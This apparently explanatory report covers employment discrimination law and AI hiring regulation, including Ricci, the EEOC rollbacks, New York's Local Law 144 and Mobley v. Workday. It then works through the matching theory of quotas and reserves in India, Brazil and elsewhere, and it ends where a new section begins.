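*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how little an employer can do once test results are in. New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain, and 16 of 25 white candidates passed, compared with 3 of 8 black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact claim over this exam and a similar one for lieutenants, so it threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify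 only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The pass rates alone were not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

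Two older decisions permit some voluntary affirmative action plans. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) allowed a company and a union to give black workers half the places in a training programme until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) allowed a county to count sex as one factor in promotions to jobs that very few women held. Both plans were temporary responses to a marked imbalance.

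The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action plans, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) says that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith. FindLaw reports that former EEOC officials responded by pointing out that the Supreme Court has not overturned *Weber* or *Johnson*. Those precedents still support an employer with such a plan, but the employer would be relying on a Supreme Court quite different from the one that decided them.

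*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made these plans easier to challenge in some parts of the country. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that the department had passed her over and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The lower courts required extra evidence that the department was the unusual kind of employer that discriminates against a majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, so a man who loses a job because of a corrective rule now has to meet the same standard of proof as any other discrimination plaintiff.

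### The federal retreat

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that the EEOC had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website that January. Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provision, so applicants can still sue. But they have lost much of the help a federal agency could give them, which matters when the evidence is inside an employer's software.

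In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further and called the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026), in the Courthouse News Service report *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, writes that the office argued that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers towards race-based decisions. The office said the law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume selection procedures to be job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job. Almost any screening tool that claims to measure skills could meet that standard.

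Former EEOC officials replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the two bans as compatible. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they also complained that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed and ignores how the majority reconciled the two bans. This objection is strong because the majority assumed that disparate-impact liability was valid and set out when an employer may act to avoid it. Courts do not have to follow the office's opinion.

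Federal guidance may soon drop the four-fifths rule. The EEOC sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, New York City's rules will still use the impact ratio, and courts will still need some way to judge whether a gap is large.

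### Tie-breaks in Europe

EU law gives employers more room to prefer the under-represented sex, but mainly when candidates are equally qualified. The Court of Justice set the limits in a series of cases, each concerning something close to a choice rule.

| Case | Rule in a field where one sex is under-represented | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | An equally qualified woman automatically gets the post | Unlawful |
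| *Marschall* (1997) | An equally qualified woman gets the post unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance his way | Lawful, if the employer assesses every candidate objectively |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex beats a better qualified one, unless the difference is too great | Unlawful |

The Court has been more lenient about earlier stages of hiring. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule from the German state of Hesse that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where few women worked. An interview lets a candidate compete for a job without determining who gets it.

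The 2022 directive on company boards turns the *Marschall* rule into a duty. Its target is for members of the under-represented sex to hold at least 40 per cent of non-executive seats or 33 per cent of all directors' seats in large listed companies by 30 June 2026. Companies that fall short must set clear, neutral selection criteria in advance and compare candidates against them. If two candidates are equally qualified, the company must prefer the one from the under-represented sex, unless there are weightier legal reasons to choose the other. A rejected candidate can ask to see the criteria and the comparison.

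A tie-break has more effect the more often candidates tie. An employer that scores people to one decimal place will rarely use it, while one that sorts them into three grades will use it often. In the example with North and South, the eight scores that employers see are all different, so a tie-break would change nothing. The second group's best candidate would still appear as a 63 and lose to a 70. A tie-break can correct an imbalance only among candidates whom the employer already rates as equal, so it leaves any bias in the ratings in place. Some countries allow preference even without a tie, as India does by reserving some public posts for certain groups.

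### Rules for hiring software

Recent laws on AI in hiring mostly add testing, notice and record-keeping to these older bans. The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Employers must keep logs, tell candidates they are using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for employment systems. The Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

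New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, comes closest to making the impact ratio a legal requirement. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent, that comparison may miss a gap between groups in who gets interviewed. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though someone could still sue under another law.

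Enforcement has been weak. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but in December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found only one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's own auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether their tools substantially assist a decision, so a missing audit may mean a violation or a narrow reading of the law.

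State rules put more weight on effects. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its existing discrimination law to automated systems, require employers to keep the data for four years, and let courts consider whether anyone tested for bias. Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills. Colorado passed a law requiring employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but then postponed it. As of March 2026, it was expected to take effect at the end of June (HR Dive, 2026).

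### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California is the largest test of how the older laws apply to software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through portals run by Workday, a personnel software company, and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

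US discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Workday, the vendor in the case, had argued that a software vendor is not an employer. A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Lin also considered a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If vendors could not be agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination, because the employer would not know about it.

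Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and Workday only screened him. A job board that finds candidates for employers, or tells people about vacancies, is closer to the legal definition of an agency.

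A weak point of the agency theory is that an agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, but an employer cannot inspect a vendor's proprietary model. Chang answers that control means the right to intervene, which employers keep because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Chang also argues that the theory rests on the statute and ordinary agency law, so it does not depend on the EEOC guidance that the government has withdrawn.

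In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a provisional collective action, which people over forty can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools at issue, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday said that it does not recommend candidates. Lin replied that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only to allege plausibly that a common system had put them all at a disadvantage.

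Several rulings in 2026 have favoured the plaintiffs:

- On 6 March Lin held that job applicants, and not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, as HR Dive reports.
- On 22 June she allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this ruling a vendor answers directly for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.
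- On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue on behalf of wider classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

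Workday's filings raise serious doubt about whether its AI features caused the applicants' rejections. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that those features ever scored most of the people in the collective. It adds that, in the plaintiffs' own declarations, applicants met the same rejection or silence at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about eight per hundred applications.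 If a tool cut someone's chances from eight per cent to four, they would be rejected nearly every time with or without it. Detecting the difference would require comparing success rates across many applicants whose ages are known.

### Testing for bias without deciding by group

Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing or estimating which group each candidate belongs to, but the simplest protection against a disparate treatment claim is to keep that information from whoever makes the decision. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. This helps answer a disparate treatment claim, but the tools could still have a disparate impact.

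The Workday case also shows how hard the evidence can be to get. Bot Mutiny reports from Workday's filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it. In a 2025 ruling reproduced by Counsel Stack, the court accepted Workday's statement that it did not have the kind of group-membership data the plaintiffs wanted for checking its models. In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because under its contracts the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The court also protected Workday's internal bias tests from disclosure. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) attributes this to attorney-client privilege, since the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results. The ruling may encourage companies to test honestly,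 because a bad result need not become evidence against them, but it also means that applicants may never learn what the tests found.

Employers can ask candidates for their sex or ethnicity on a voluntary form, store the answers separately from the applications, and use them only to calculate rates for each group. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under tight safeguards. US policy is moving away from collecting such data. The EEOC has voted 2–1 to propose ending large employers' reports on the demographic make-up of their workforce, though the law firm Seyfarth notes that the reports remain compulsory until a final rule is issued. These reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to check whom a screening tool rejected.

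The employer that interviewed 60 of 200 women could bring its ratio to exactly 0.8 by interviewing four more, but picking them because they are women would be disparate treatment. It could instead find out which part of the screen causes the gap and, before the next round, drop a question that does not predict performance. Software makes this kind of redesign easier, because a developer can train many versions of a model, test them all on past applicants and keep one that is about as accurate as the best but has a smaller gap. That model does not use anyone's group as an input and applies the same rule to everybody, but the developer chose it partly for its effect on groups. *Ricci* seems to permit this because it allows employers to consider fairness when designing a test, before anyone takes it. An official who shares the Office of Legal Counsel's view of disparate impact could still call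 the choice race-based, and US courts have not settled the question.

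## How can quotas and reserved places be built into hiring?

An employer can also keep test scores as they are and change how it turns them into hires, usually by limiting one group's places or reserving some for another. American employers can rarely do this by race or sex, and EU law mostly allows such preferences only to break ties. India requires this approach for government jobs, and Brazil, France and the Australian state of New South Wales have used some form of it in public hiring. Small details of these rules determine who gets a job, and a badly designed rule can take jobs away from the people legislators wanted to help.

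### Choice rules

So far, an employer with *q* places has taken the *q* applicants it ranks highest. A choice rule generalizes this by picking, from any set *A* of applicants, a set *C*(*A*) of at most *q* of them. An employer with four places might take the best four applicants, the best four with no more than three men, or the best woman followed by the best three of the remaining applicants. In each round of deferred acceptance, the employer applies its rule to the new applicants together with those it already holds, and rejects anyone the rule doesn't pick.

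For the result to be reliably stable, the rule needs a property called substitutability. As defined in Aygün and Turhan's *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2019, revised November 2026), this means that an employer that rejects an applicant from some set must still reject that applicant when another person joins the set. Deferred acceptance treats every rejection as final, so it works only if employers never want a rejected applicant back.

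Suppose an employer with two places will hire either one man and one woman or nobody. A man applies in the first round, and the employer turns him down because no woman has applied. When a woman applies in the second round, the employer turns her down too, because it has already rejected the man. The procedure therefore prevents the employer from hiring them both, an outcome all three might prefer.

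The second property, size monotonicity, means that an employer never hires fewer people because more have applied. Together with substitutability, it keeps deferred acceptance strategy-proof for candidates when the candidates propose. To see what can go wrong without it, suppose firm X can afford two juniors, *a* and *b*, or one senior, *c*, and takes *c* whenever *c* applies. Firms Y and Z have one place each. Y ranks the candidates in the order *a*, *r*, *c*, and Z prefers *b* to *r*.

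| Candidate | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Y | Z |
| *a* | X | Y |
| *b* | X | Z |
| *c* | Y | X |

If *r* reports honestly, Y takes *r* and rejects *c*, who moves on to X. X accepts *c* and drops both *a* and *b*. Then *a* takes *r*'s place at Y and *b* takes the place at Z, which leaves *r* without a job. If *r* lists only Z, nobody is rejected and *r* works at Z. *r* gains by lying because X dropped two people to take one. With both properties, an employer that accepts a newcomer drops at most one person.

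### Caps that backfire

A quota here means a cap on the places a group may take, so an employer that wants to hire more people from a protected group would cap everyone else. In everyday speech the word often means a number of places that a group is sure to get. In the examples that follow, *m* marks candidates in the protected group and M marks the others.

Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, give an example in which a cap on one group (M) hurts a member of the group it was supposed to help (*m*). Put in terms of jobs, employer A has two places and employer B has one. M1 and M2 want to work at A, and *m*1 wants to work at B. Without a cap, all three get their first choice. If A may take only one M, it keeps M1 and rejects M2, who applies to B. B ranks M2 above *m*1, so *m*1 ends up at A. The cap leaves M2 and *m*1 worse off and M1 no better off.

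In *School choice*, Kojima (2012) proved that in some markets affirmative action hurts every minority student under any stable mechanism. An organiser in such a market cannot fix the problem by switching to another stable mechanism.

Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013), in *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, proposed reserves instead. An employer with *r* reserved places first takes up to *r* of its best protected applicants, then fills its remaining places with the best remaining applicants. If too few protected candidates apply, others can have the reserved places. In the example, A reserves one place, but *m*1 does not apply, so A takes both M1 and M2, and everyone again gets their first choice.

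Hafalir and colleagues proved that, under candidate-proposing deferred acceptance, any set of caps can be replaced with reserves without making any candidate worse off. Each reserve equals the employer's total places minus the cap, so an employer with ten places and a cap of seven gets a reserve of three. The proof starts from a stable matching under the caps. When reserves replace the caps, the only new blocking pairs involve an M who wants a place that a cap has kept empty. Giving people the empty places they want frees other places, which can go to others in turn. Each step helps someone and hurts nobody, and the process ends at a matching that is stable under the reserves.

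Quotas and reserved places differ only when reserved places would otherwise stay empty. *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice* (2021) shows that they give identical results if, in the first round, every employer with a reserve gets at least as many protected applicants as it has reserved places. Shortages do happen, as in a case Hafalir and colleagues mention, where a parent in Louisville, Kentucky, sued over a cap that kept a child out of a school with plenty of empty seats.

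Their simulations suggest that caps often backfire. In some simulated school markets, caps left up to 25 per cent of minority students and 55 per cent of majority students worse off than with no policy. Replacing caps with reserves helped up to 30 per cent of minority students and up to 50 per cent of majority students. These figures depend on how the simulated students and schools rank each other, but the theorem holds for any preferences.

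A reserve can still hurt a protected candidate. Suppose employers A, B and C have one place each and all rank M1 first, *m*1 second and *m*2 third, where *m*1 and *m*2 are the protected candidates. M1 prefers A, then C. *m*1 prefers C, then A. *m*2 prefers A, then B. Without a reserve, M1 gets A, *m*1 gets C and *m*2 gets B. If A reserves its place for protected candidates, it takes *m*2 over M1, who then goes to C and displaces *m*1. *m*1 then goes to A and displaces *m*2, who goes to B. *m*1 therefore gets its second choice instead of its first, and *m*2 gets the same place as without the reserve.

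Hafalir and colleagues proved that a reserve never makes all protected candidates worse off, and in their simulations about fifty gained for each one who lost. An organiser can prevent these losses by having every employer reserve at least as many places as protected candidates would have won there without a reserve. Hafalir and colleagues suggest estimating these numbers from past years, because candidates might manipulate a system that first ran a trial match on their current lists.

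Strict minimum numbers are harder to handle than reserves. Che and colleagues report a result by Ehlers and others that, if employers must meet fixed minimums and maximums for each group, sometimes no assignment avoids both justified envy and wasted places, even if envy counts only between members of the same group. If the numbers are only targets that change whom an employer prefers, one always exists. Candidate-proposing deferred acceptance finds the best such assignment for candidates, and the employer-proposing version comes closest to the targets.

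Reserves may behave differently in ordinary hiring, where an auditor cannot see everyone's preferences. Hafalir and colleagues cite Roland Fryer's argument that targets turn into fixed quotas when auditors know little about how an employer hires. An auditor cannot tell whether an employer missed its target because few protected candidates applied or because it rejected them. A clearinghouse has everyone's preference lists, so it can show which happened, but a firm that hires through its own website may find it safer to treat the target as a quota.

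### The order of filling places

An organiser can run a reserve by splitting the employer into two parts. One part holds the open places and ranks everyone by score. The other holds the reserved places and ranks all protected candidates ahead of everyone else. Each candidate who lists the employer applies to one part and then to the other, and the organiser runs ordinary deferred acceptance. Hafalir and colleagues use this split to show that their mechanism keeps its good properties. But the organiser must decide which part candidates try first.

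Suppose an employer has four places, one of them reserved.

| Candidate | Score | Reserved place filled first | Open places filled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*1 | 100 | Reserved place | Open place |
| M1 | 90 | Open place | Open place |
| M2 | 80 | Open place | Open place |
| M3 | 70 | Open place | Rejected |
| *m*2 | 60 | Rejected | Reserved place |

Filling the reserved place first makes the reserve a minimum guarantee. Here the guarantee has no effect, because *m*1 would have got a job anyway. Filling the open places first makes the reserve "over and above" what the group wins in open competition, so *m*2 gets a job and M3 does not. A minimum guarantee with two reserved places would give the same result. The number of reserved places therefore means little unless the employer also says which places it fills first.

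Boston reserved half the seats at its schools for children who lived within walking distance, and Che and colleagues report that the policy gave these children almost no advantage. The district filled the reserved seats first, so they went to the local children with the best lottery numbers. The remaining local children had worse numbers and mostly lost the open seats to children from elsewhere. If the district had filled the open seats first, more local children would have got in.

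### India's two kinds of reservation

India uses both vertical and horizontal reservations to fill public jobs. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (Aygün and Turhan, 2023) reports that vertical reservations set aside 15 per cent of posts for Scheduled Castes, 7.5 per cent for Scheduled Tribes, 27 per cent for Other Backward Classes and 10 per cent for Economically Weaker Sections. The remaining 40.5 per cent are open to everyone, including people outside these four groups, who belong to the general category. Horizontal reservations protect groups such as women and people with disabilities within each category, including the open one.

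In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), the Supreme Court held that vertical reservations are "over and above", meaning that a Scheduled Caste candidate who scores well enough for an open post takes that post and leaves the reserved ones for others. Horizontal reservations are minimum guarantees, so a woman who wins a post on her score counts towards the minimum for women. Vertical reservations are stricter than the reserves of Hafalir and colleagues, because people outside the group generally cannot take its unfilled posts. Public universities make an exception for unfilled places reserved for Other Backward Classes.

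The judgment did not explain how to apply both kinds together. The Court supplied a procedure in *Anil Kumar Gupta* (1995), but *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2019) shows that it was flawed. To meet the minimum for women among the open posts, the procedure considered only general-category women and those women from reserved groups who had already scored high enough for an open post.

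Their example has three posts. Two are open, and one of these must go to a woman if possible. The third is reserved for Scheduled Castes. The table lists the candidates from highest to lowest score.

| Candidate | 1995 procedure | Repaired procedure |
|---|---|---|
| General-category man | Open post | Open post |
| General-category man | No post | No post |
| Scheduled Caste man | Scheduled Caste post | Scheduled Caste post |
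| Scheduled Caste woman | No post | Open post for a woman |
| General-category woman | Open post for a woman | No post |

The Scheduled Caste woman outscores the general-category woman but loses the job to her. She could have won by not declaring her caste, since declaration is voluntary. That may not always work, because officials can often infer caste from a surname or a diploma. Sönmez and Yenmez document officials in parts of India using such clues to keep women out of open posts. By June 2021, a search of Supreme Court and high court records found 2,067 cases about horizontal reservations.

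The fix is to let all women compete for the open posts reserved for women. Sönmez and Yenmez circulated this proposal in March 2019. In August 2020 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state to use the same procedure, and in December the Supreme Court endorsed it in *Saurav Yadav* and abolished the old one. The Supreme Court did not require the new procedure, but it did require that any procedure fill every post that has an eligible candidate, meet as many horizontal minimums as possible, create no justified envy, and give an open post to anyone who earns one, even with the help of a horizontal reservation. Sönmez and Yenmez prove that only the new procedure meets all four requirements, as long as nobody belongs to two horizontal groups.

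Under the repaired procedure, no general-category candidate gains a post, and some may lose one. The reserved groups together get at least as many posts as before if enough of their members apply.

### People who belong to two groups

A woman with a disability could count towards the minimum for women, the minimum for people with disabilities, or both. Indian law does not specify which. Sönmez and Yenmez recommend counting each person once. Their procedure first fills as many reserved places as possible, using merit to choose among the ways of doing so.

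Counting people towards every group they belong to can break substitutability. Suppose an employer with two posts must hire at least one woman and one person with a disability if it can. A man without a disability scores 90, a woman without a disability scores 80 and a man with a disability scores 70. The employer has to hire the woman and the man with a disability, and reject the man who scored 90. If a woman with a disability then applies and scores 75, she meets both minimums by herself, so the employer's best choice is to hire her and the man it has already rejected. Aygün and Turhan prove that when groups overlap like this, every rule that meets the minimums without giving up merit needlessly has the same fault. In some markets with only two institutions, no stable matching exists.

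They also show that the problem disappears if the reservations are hierarchical, meaning that any two groups either don't overlap or one contains the other. India's disability law, for example, reserves 4 per cent of posts for people with disabilities, including 1 per cent for people who are blind or have low vision and 1 per cent for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. The state of Tamil Nadu reserves places for poor widows within its reservation for women.

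Under their rule for these cases, the employer starts with the innermost groups and hires the best members of each up to its minimum. These hires count towards any larger group that contains them, and the employer hires more from the larger group only if its own minimum is still unmet. The remaining posts go to the highest scorers left. If we rank these hires by score and do the same for any other set that meets the minimums, each hire scores at least as high as the person at the same rank in the other set. The rule also satisfies substitutability and size monotonicity, so deferred acceptance with it is stable and strategy-proof.

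Minimums protect more people when each hire counts towards only one. Suppose there are four posts, with a minimum of one for women and one for poor widows. Three men score 90, 80 and 70, a woman who is not a widow scores 60, and a poor widow scores 50. If the widow counts towards both minimums, the employer hires her and the three men. If she counts towards only one, it must hire both women and the top two men. Aygün and Turhan suggest counting a hire towards both minimums where merit matters most, and towards only one where representation does. Odisha requires counting towards both, but elsewhere whoever runs the hiring can often choose.

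### Hiring from a pool over time

Governments often test candidates once and then hire from the resulting list as jobs come up, so nobody knows at the start how many people they will hire. In *Hiring from a Pool of Workers*, Abizada and Bó (2020) report that Britain's civil service keeps its reserve list for 12 months and that the results of competitions in Brazil stay valid for two years.

When an employer hires by score alone, taking the best five candidates four times gives the same people as taking the best twenty at once. Abizada and Bó call this property aggregation independence, meaning that who is hired depends on the total number of hires and not on how the employer divides them into rounds. An ordinary minority reserve lacks this property, so dividing the same number of hires into rounds differently can change who is hired.

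Suppose half of an employer's hires should come from a protected group. The protected candidates *m*1, *m*2 and *m*3 score 100, 99 and 50, and the other candidates, M1 and M2, score 98 and 97. If the employer hires four people at once, it reserves two places for *m*1 and *m*2, and M1 and M2 take the other two. If it hires two people now and two later, it reserves one place each time. In the first round, *m*1 takes the reserved place and *m*2 wins the open one. In the second, *m*3, the only protected candidate left, takes the reserved place and M1 takes the open one. M2 loses to someone who scored 47 points less, although the first round had already supplied enough protected hires for both rounds.

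A manager who wanted to hire *m*3 could split the vacancies to do so. Even an honest manager could do a lot of damage by hiring one person at a time, because half a reserved place rounds up to a whole one, so every job becomes reserved. In another example, four unprotected candidates score 100, 90, 80 and 70, and four protected ones score 60, 50, 40 and 30. Hiring four people at once selects the top two from each group, with an average score of 75, while hiring them one by one selects all four protected candidates, with an average of 45. Decisions made over several rounds are also harder for rejected candidates to check, because they need to know the size of every round as well as the scores.

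Abizada and Bó's solution, sequential adjusted minority reserves, keeps a running count. Let *t* be the target share, *N* the total number of people hired by the end of the current round, and *h* the number of protected candidates already hired. The employer reserves

max(*tN* − *h*, 0)

places in this round, rounding up if necessary, and fills the rest by score. In the second round of the first example, *N* is 4, *t* is 0.5 and *h* is 2, so it reserves nothing and hires M1 and M2, just as it would have done all at once. Abizada and Bó prove that this is the only aggregation-independent rule that matches an ordinary minority reserve when there is a single round.

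The rules that Abizada and Bó examined in three countries, as these stood in 2020, had different faults. Brazil's 2014 law gives black candidates priority for 20 per cent of federal vacancies. In the procedure they describe, officials divide the pool at the start into a list of top-scoring black candidates and a list of everyone else, and hire from each in proportion. The method is aggregation-independent, but strong black candidates can lose out under it. For example, if the share were half, two black candidates, *m*1 and *m*2, might score 100 and 90, while two others, M1 and M2, score 80 and 50. With two names on each list and two vacancies, *m*1 and M1 get the jobs, although *m*2 would have beaten M1 without affirmative action.

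New South Wales offered firefighter training to equal numbers of the best men and women. Under this rule, if two women score 100 and 90 and two men score 80 and 50, an employer with two places must reject the second woman and accept a man who scored 10 points less. Guaranteeing at least one place for a woman would give both places to women.

French law requires at least 6 per cent of public vacancies to go to people with disabilities, and institutions hold separate competitions for these candidates at irregular times. Since no law fixes the number or timing of these competitions, Abizada and Bó devised and tested two plausible policies. One holds an open competition first and makes up any shortfall later, so it can miss the target in the first round. The other reserves places from the start. It works well if every candidate with a disability enters both competitions and is ranked in the same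 order relative to the others in each. Otherwise, a candidate can lose to someone they beat in the disability competition, merely because that person also sat the open one. Preparing for two sets of exams takes a lot of time, so many candidates may well enter only one.

A further difficulty is that when employers share a pool, who gets hired can depend on which employer has vacancies first. Suppose employers A and B each need two people from the same five candidates as before. A wants at least half its hires to be protected, and B has no target. If A hires first, it takes *m*1 and *m*2, and B takes M1 and M2. If B hires first, it takes *m*1 and *m*2, and A takes *m*3 and M1, so M2 is not hired.

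Abizada and Bó prove that this is nearly unavoidable. Suppose at least three employers would all hire the same person first, and each uses an aggregation-independent rule. Then the order in which they hire can affect who gets a job somewhere, unless they all use the same ranking. Employers can avoid this problem by setting one target for the whole pool and applying the running count to all their hires together, but individual employers could then end up with very different proportions of protected staff.

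### Limits that cover several employers

Governments sometimes limit the total number of people hired across a region or a profession. Japan caps the number of medical residents in each region to keep doctors from concentrating in cities. When a region's hospitals had more places than the cap allowed, the organisers of the match cut each hospital's capacity to fit. Kamada and Kojima (2015), in *Efficient Matching under Distributional Constraints*, found that existing mechanisms for such limits were inefficient and unstable.

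Dividing a regional cap between hospitals in advance can waste places. For example, a region might have a cap of ten doctors and two hospitals that could each train ten, so the organisers cut each hospital to five places. If eight doctors want the first hospital and two want the second, the first rejects three and the region fills only seven of its ten places. Hafalir and colleagues describe Kamada and Kojima's alternative, a version of deferred acceptance that lets a hospital exceed its reduced capacity as long as the region stays within its cap.

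Shared limits can also make it impossible to avoid both justified envy and waste. Suppose X and Y share a budget for one job. Candidate *i* prefers X and *j* prefers Y, but X ranks *j* higher and Y ranks *i* higher. If X hires *i*, then *j* has justified envy, and if Y hires *j*, then *i* does. If Y hires *i* or X hires *j*, the match is wasteful because the person hired would rather work for the other employer and the budget allows the move. Hiring nobody wastes the job. In *Fair Matching under Constraints*, Kamada and Kojima (2024) observe that a stable matching typically does not exist under constraints. They therefore study matchings without justified envy and identify which constraints on individual schools guarantee that one such matching is every student's favorite. Their earlier paper, *Stability and strategy-proofness for matching with constraints* (Kamada and Kojima, 2018), identifies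 exactly which structures of constraints allow a mechanism to be both stable and strategy-proof for individuals.

A weaker standard for waste helps in the example. *Fairness and efficiency trade-off in two-sided matching* (Cho, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to Kamada and Kojima. Under this standard, a candidate can complain about an empty place only if the limits would let someone fill it while the candidate's current job also stays filled. Giving Y's job to *i* meets the standard because X and Y together can't afford two people, and it creates no justified envy.

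Even this standard is too demanding if candidates must also be safe in reporting their preferences honestly. Cho and colleagues consider all limits under which hiring fewer people is always allowed. They prove that no strategy-proof mechanism can rule out justified envy under every such limit and also meet the very modest requirement that no jobless candidate is kept out of an acceptable employer that has hired nobody and could take them without breaking the limit.

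They therefore allow some envy. Hamdan's relaxed rule ignores envy between people with nearby ranks, whereas a matching that is envy-free up to *k* peers lets each candidate have justified envy of at most *k* others. One of their two strategy-proof mechanisms works for any *k* the organiser chooses. In simulations, it made students much better off than a mechanism that allowed no justified envy, even when *k* was very small. An organiser would still have to explain to each candidate with justified envy why a lower-ranked candidate got the job.

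### The merit objection

Many people object to reserves because they think jobs should go to the best candidates. In the earlier example with four places, filling the open places first gives a job to someone who scored 60 instead of M3, who scored 70. M3 loses the job because of group membership, and the average score of those hired falls from 85 to 82.5. The employer's customers or the public may also be worse off, especially in jobs where mistakes are dangerous.

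The efficiency lost to a reserve depends on how far down the list an employer must go to fill it. Hafalir and colleagues cite a review by Harry Holzer and David Neumark, which found that affirmative action shifted substantial benefits to women and minorities with relatively small losses of efficiency, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether its overall effect on efficiency is positive or negative. A small average loss would not justify a reserve that forced a hospital to appoint an unqualified surgeon. An employer can prevent this by setting a minimum standard and opening the reserved place to other candidates if no one in the protected group meets it.

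Some of the loss comes from bad design. India's old procedure, Brazil's separate lists and the equal numbers in New South Wales could all reject a protected candidate and select a lower-scoring candidate from outside the group. Fixing this flaw can improve both merit and representation. The running count prevents a different loss, because the reserve no longer applies once the group has reached its share.

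M3's complaint also rests on the assumption that a ten-point gap means M3 would do the job better. Abizada and Bó cite work by Anders Sundell suggesting that exams may not be the best way to identify who suits a particular job, but that governments often have good reason to use them because interviews and CV screening leave more room for patronage. If exam scores also understate one group's ability, reserving places for that group may raise the true quality of those hired.

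## Can shortlist rules correct for biased evaluation?

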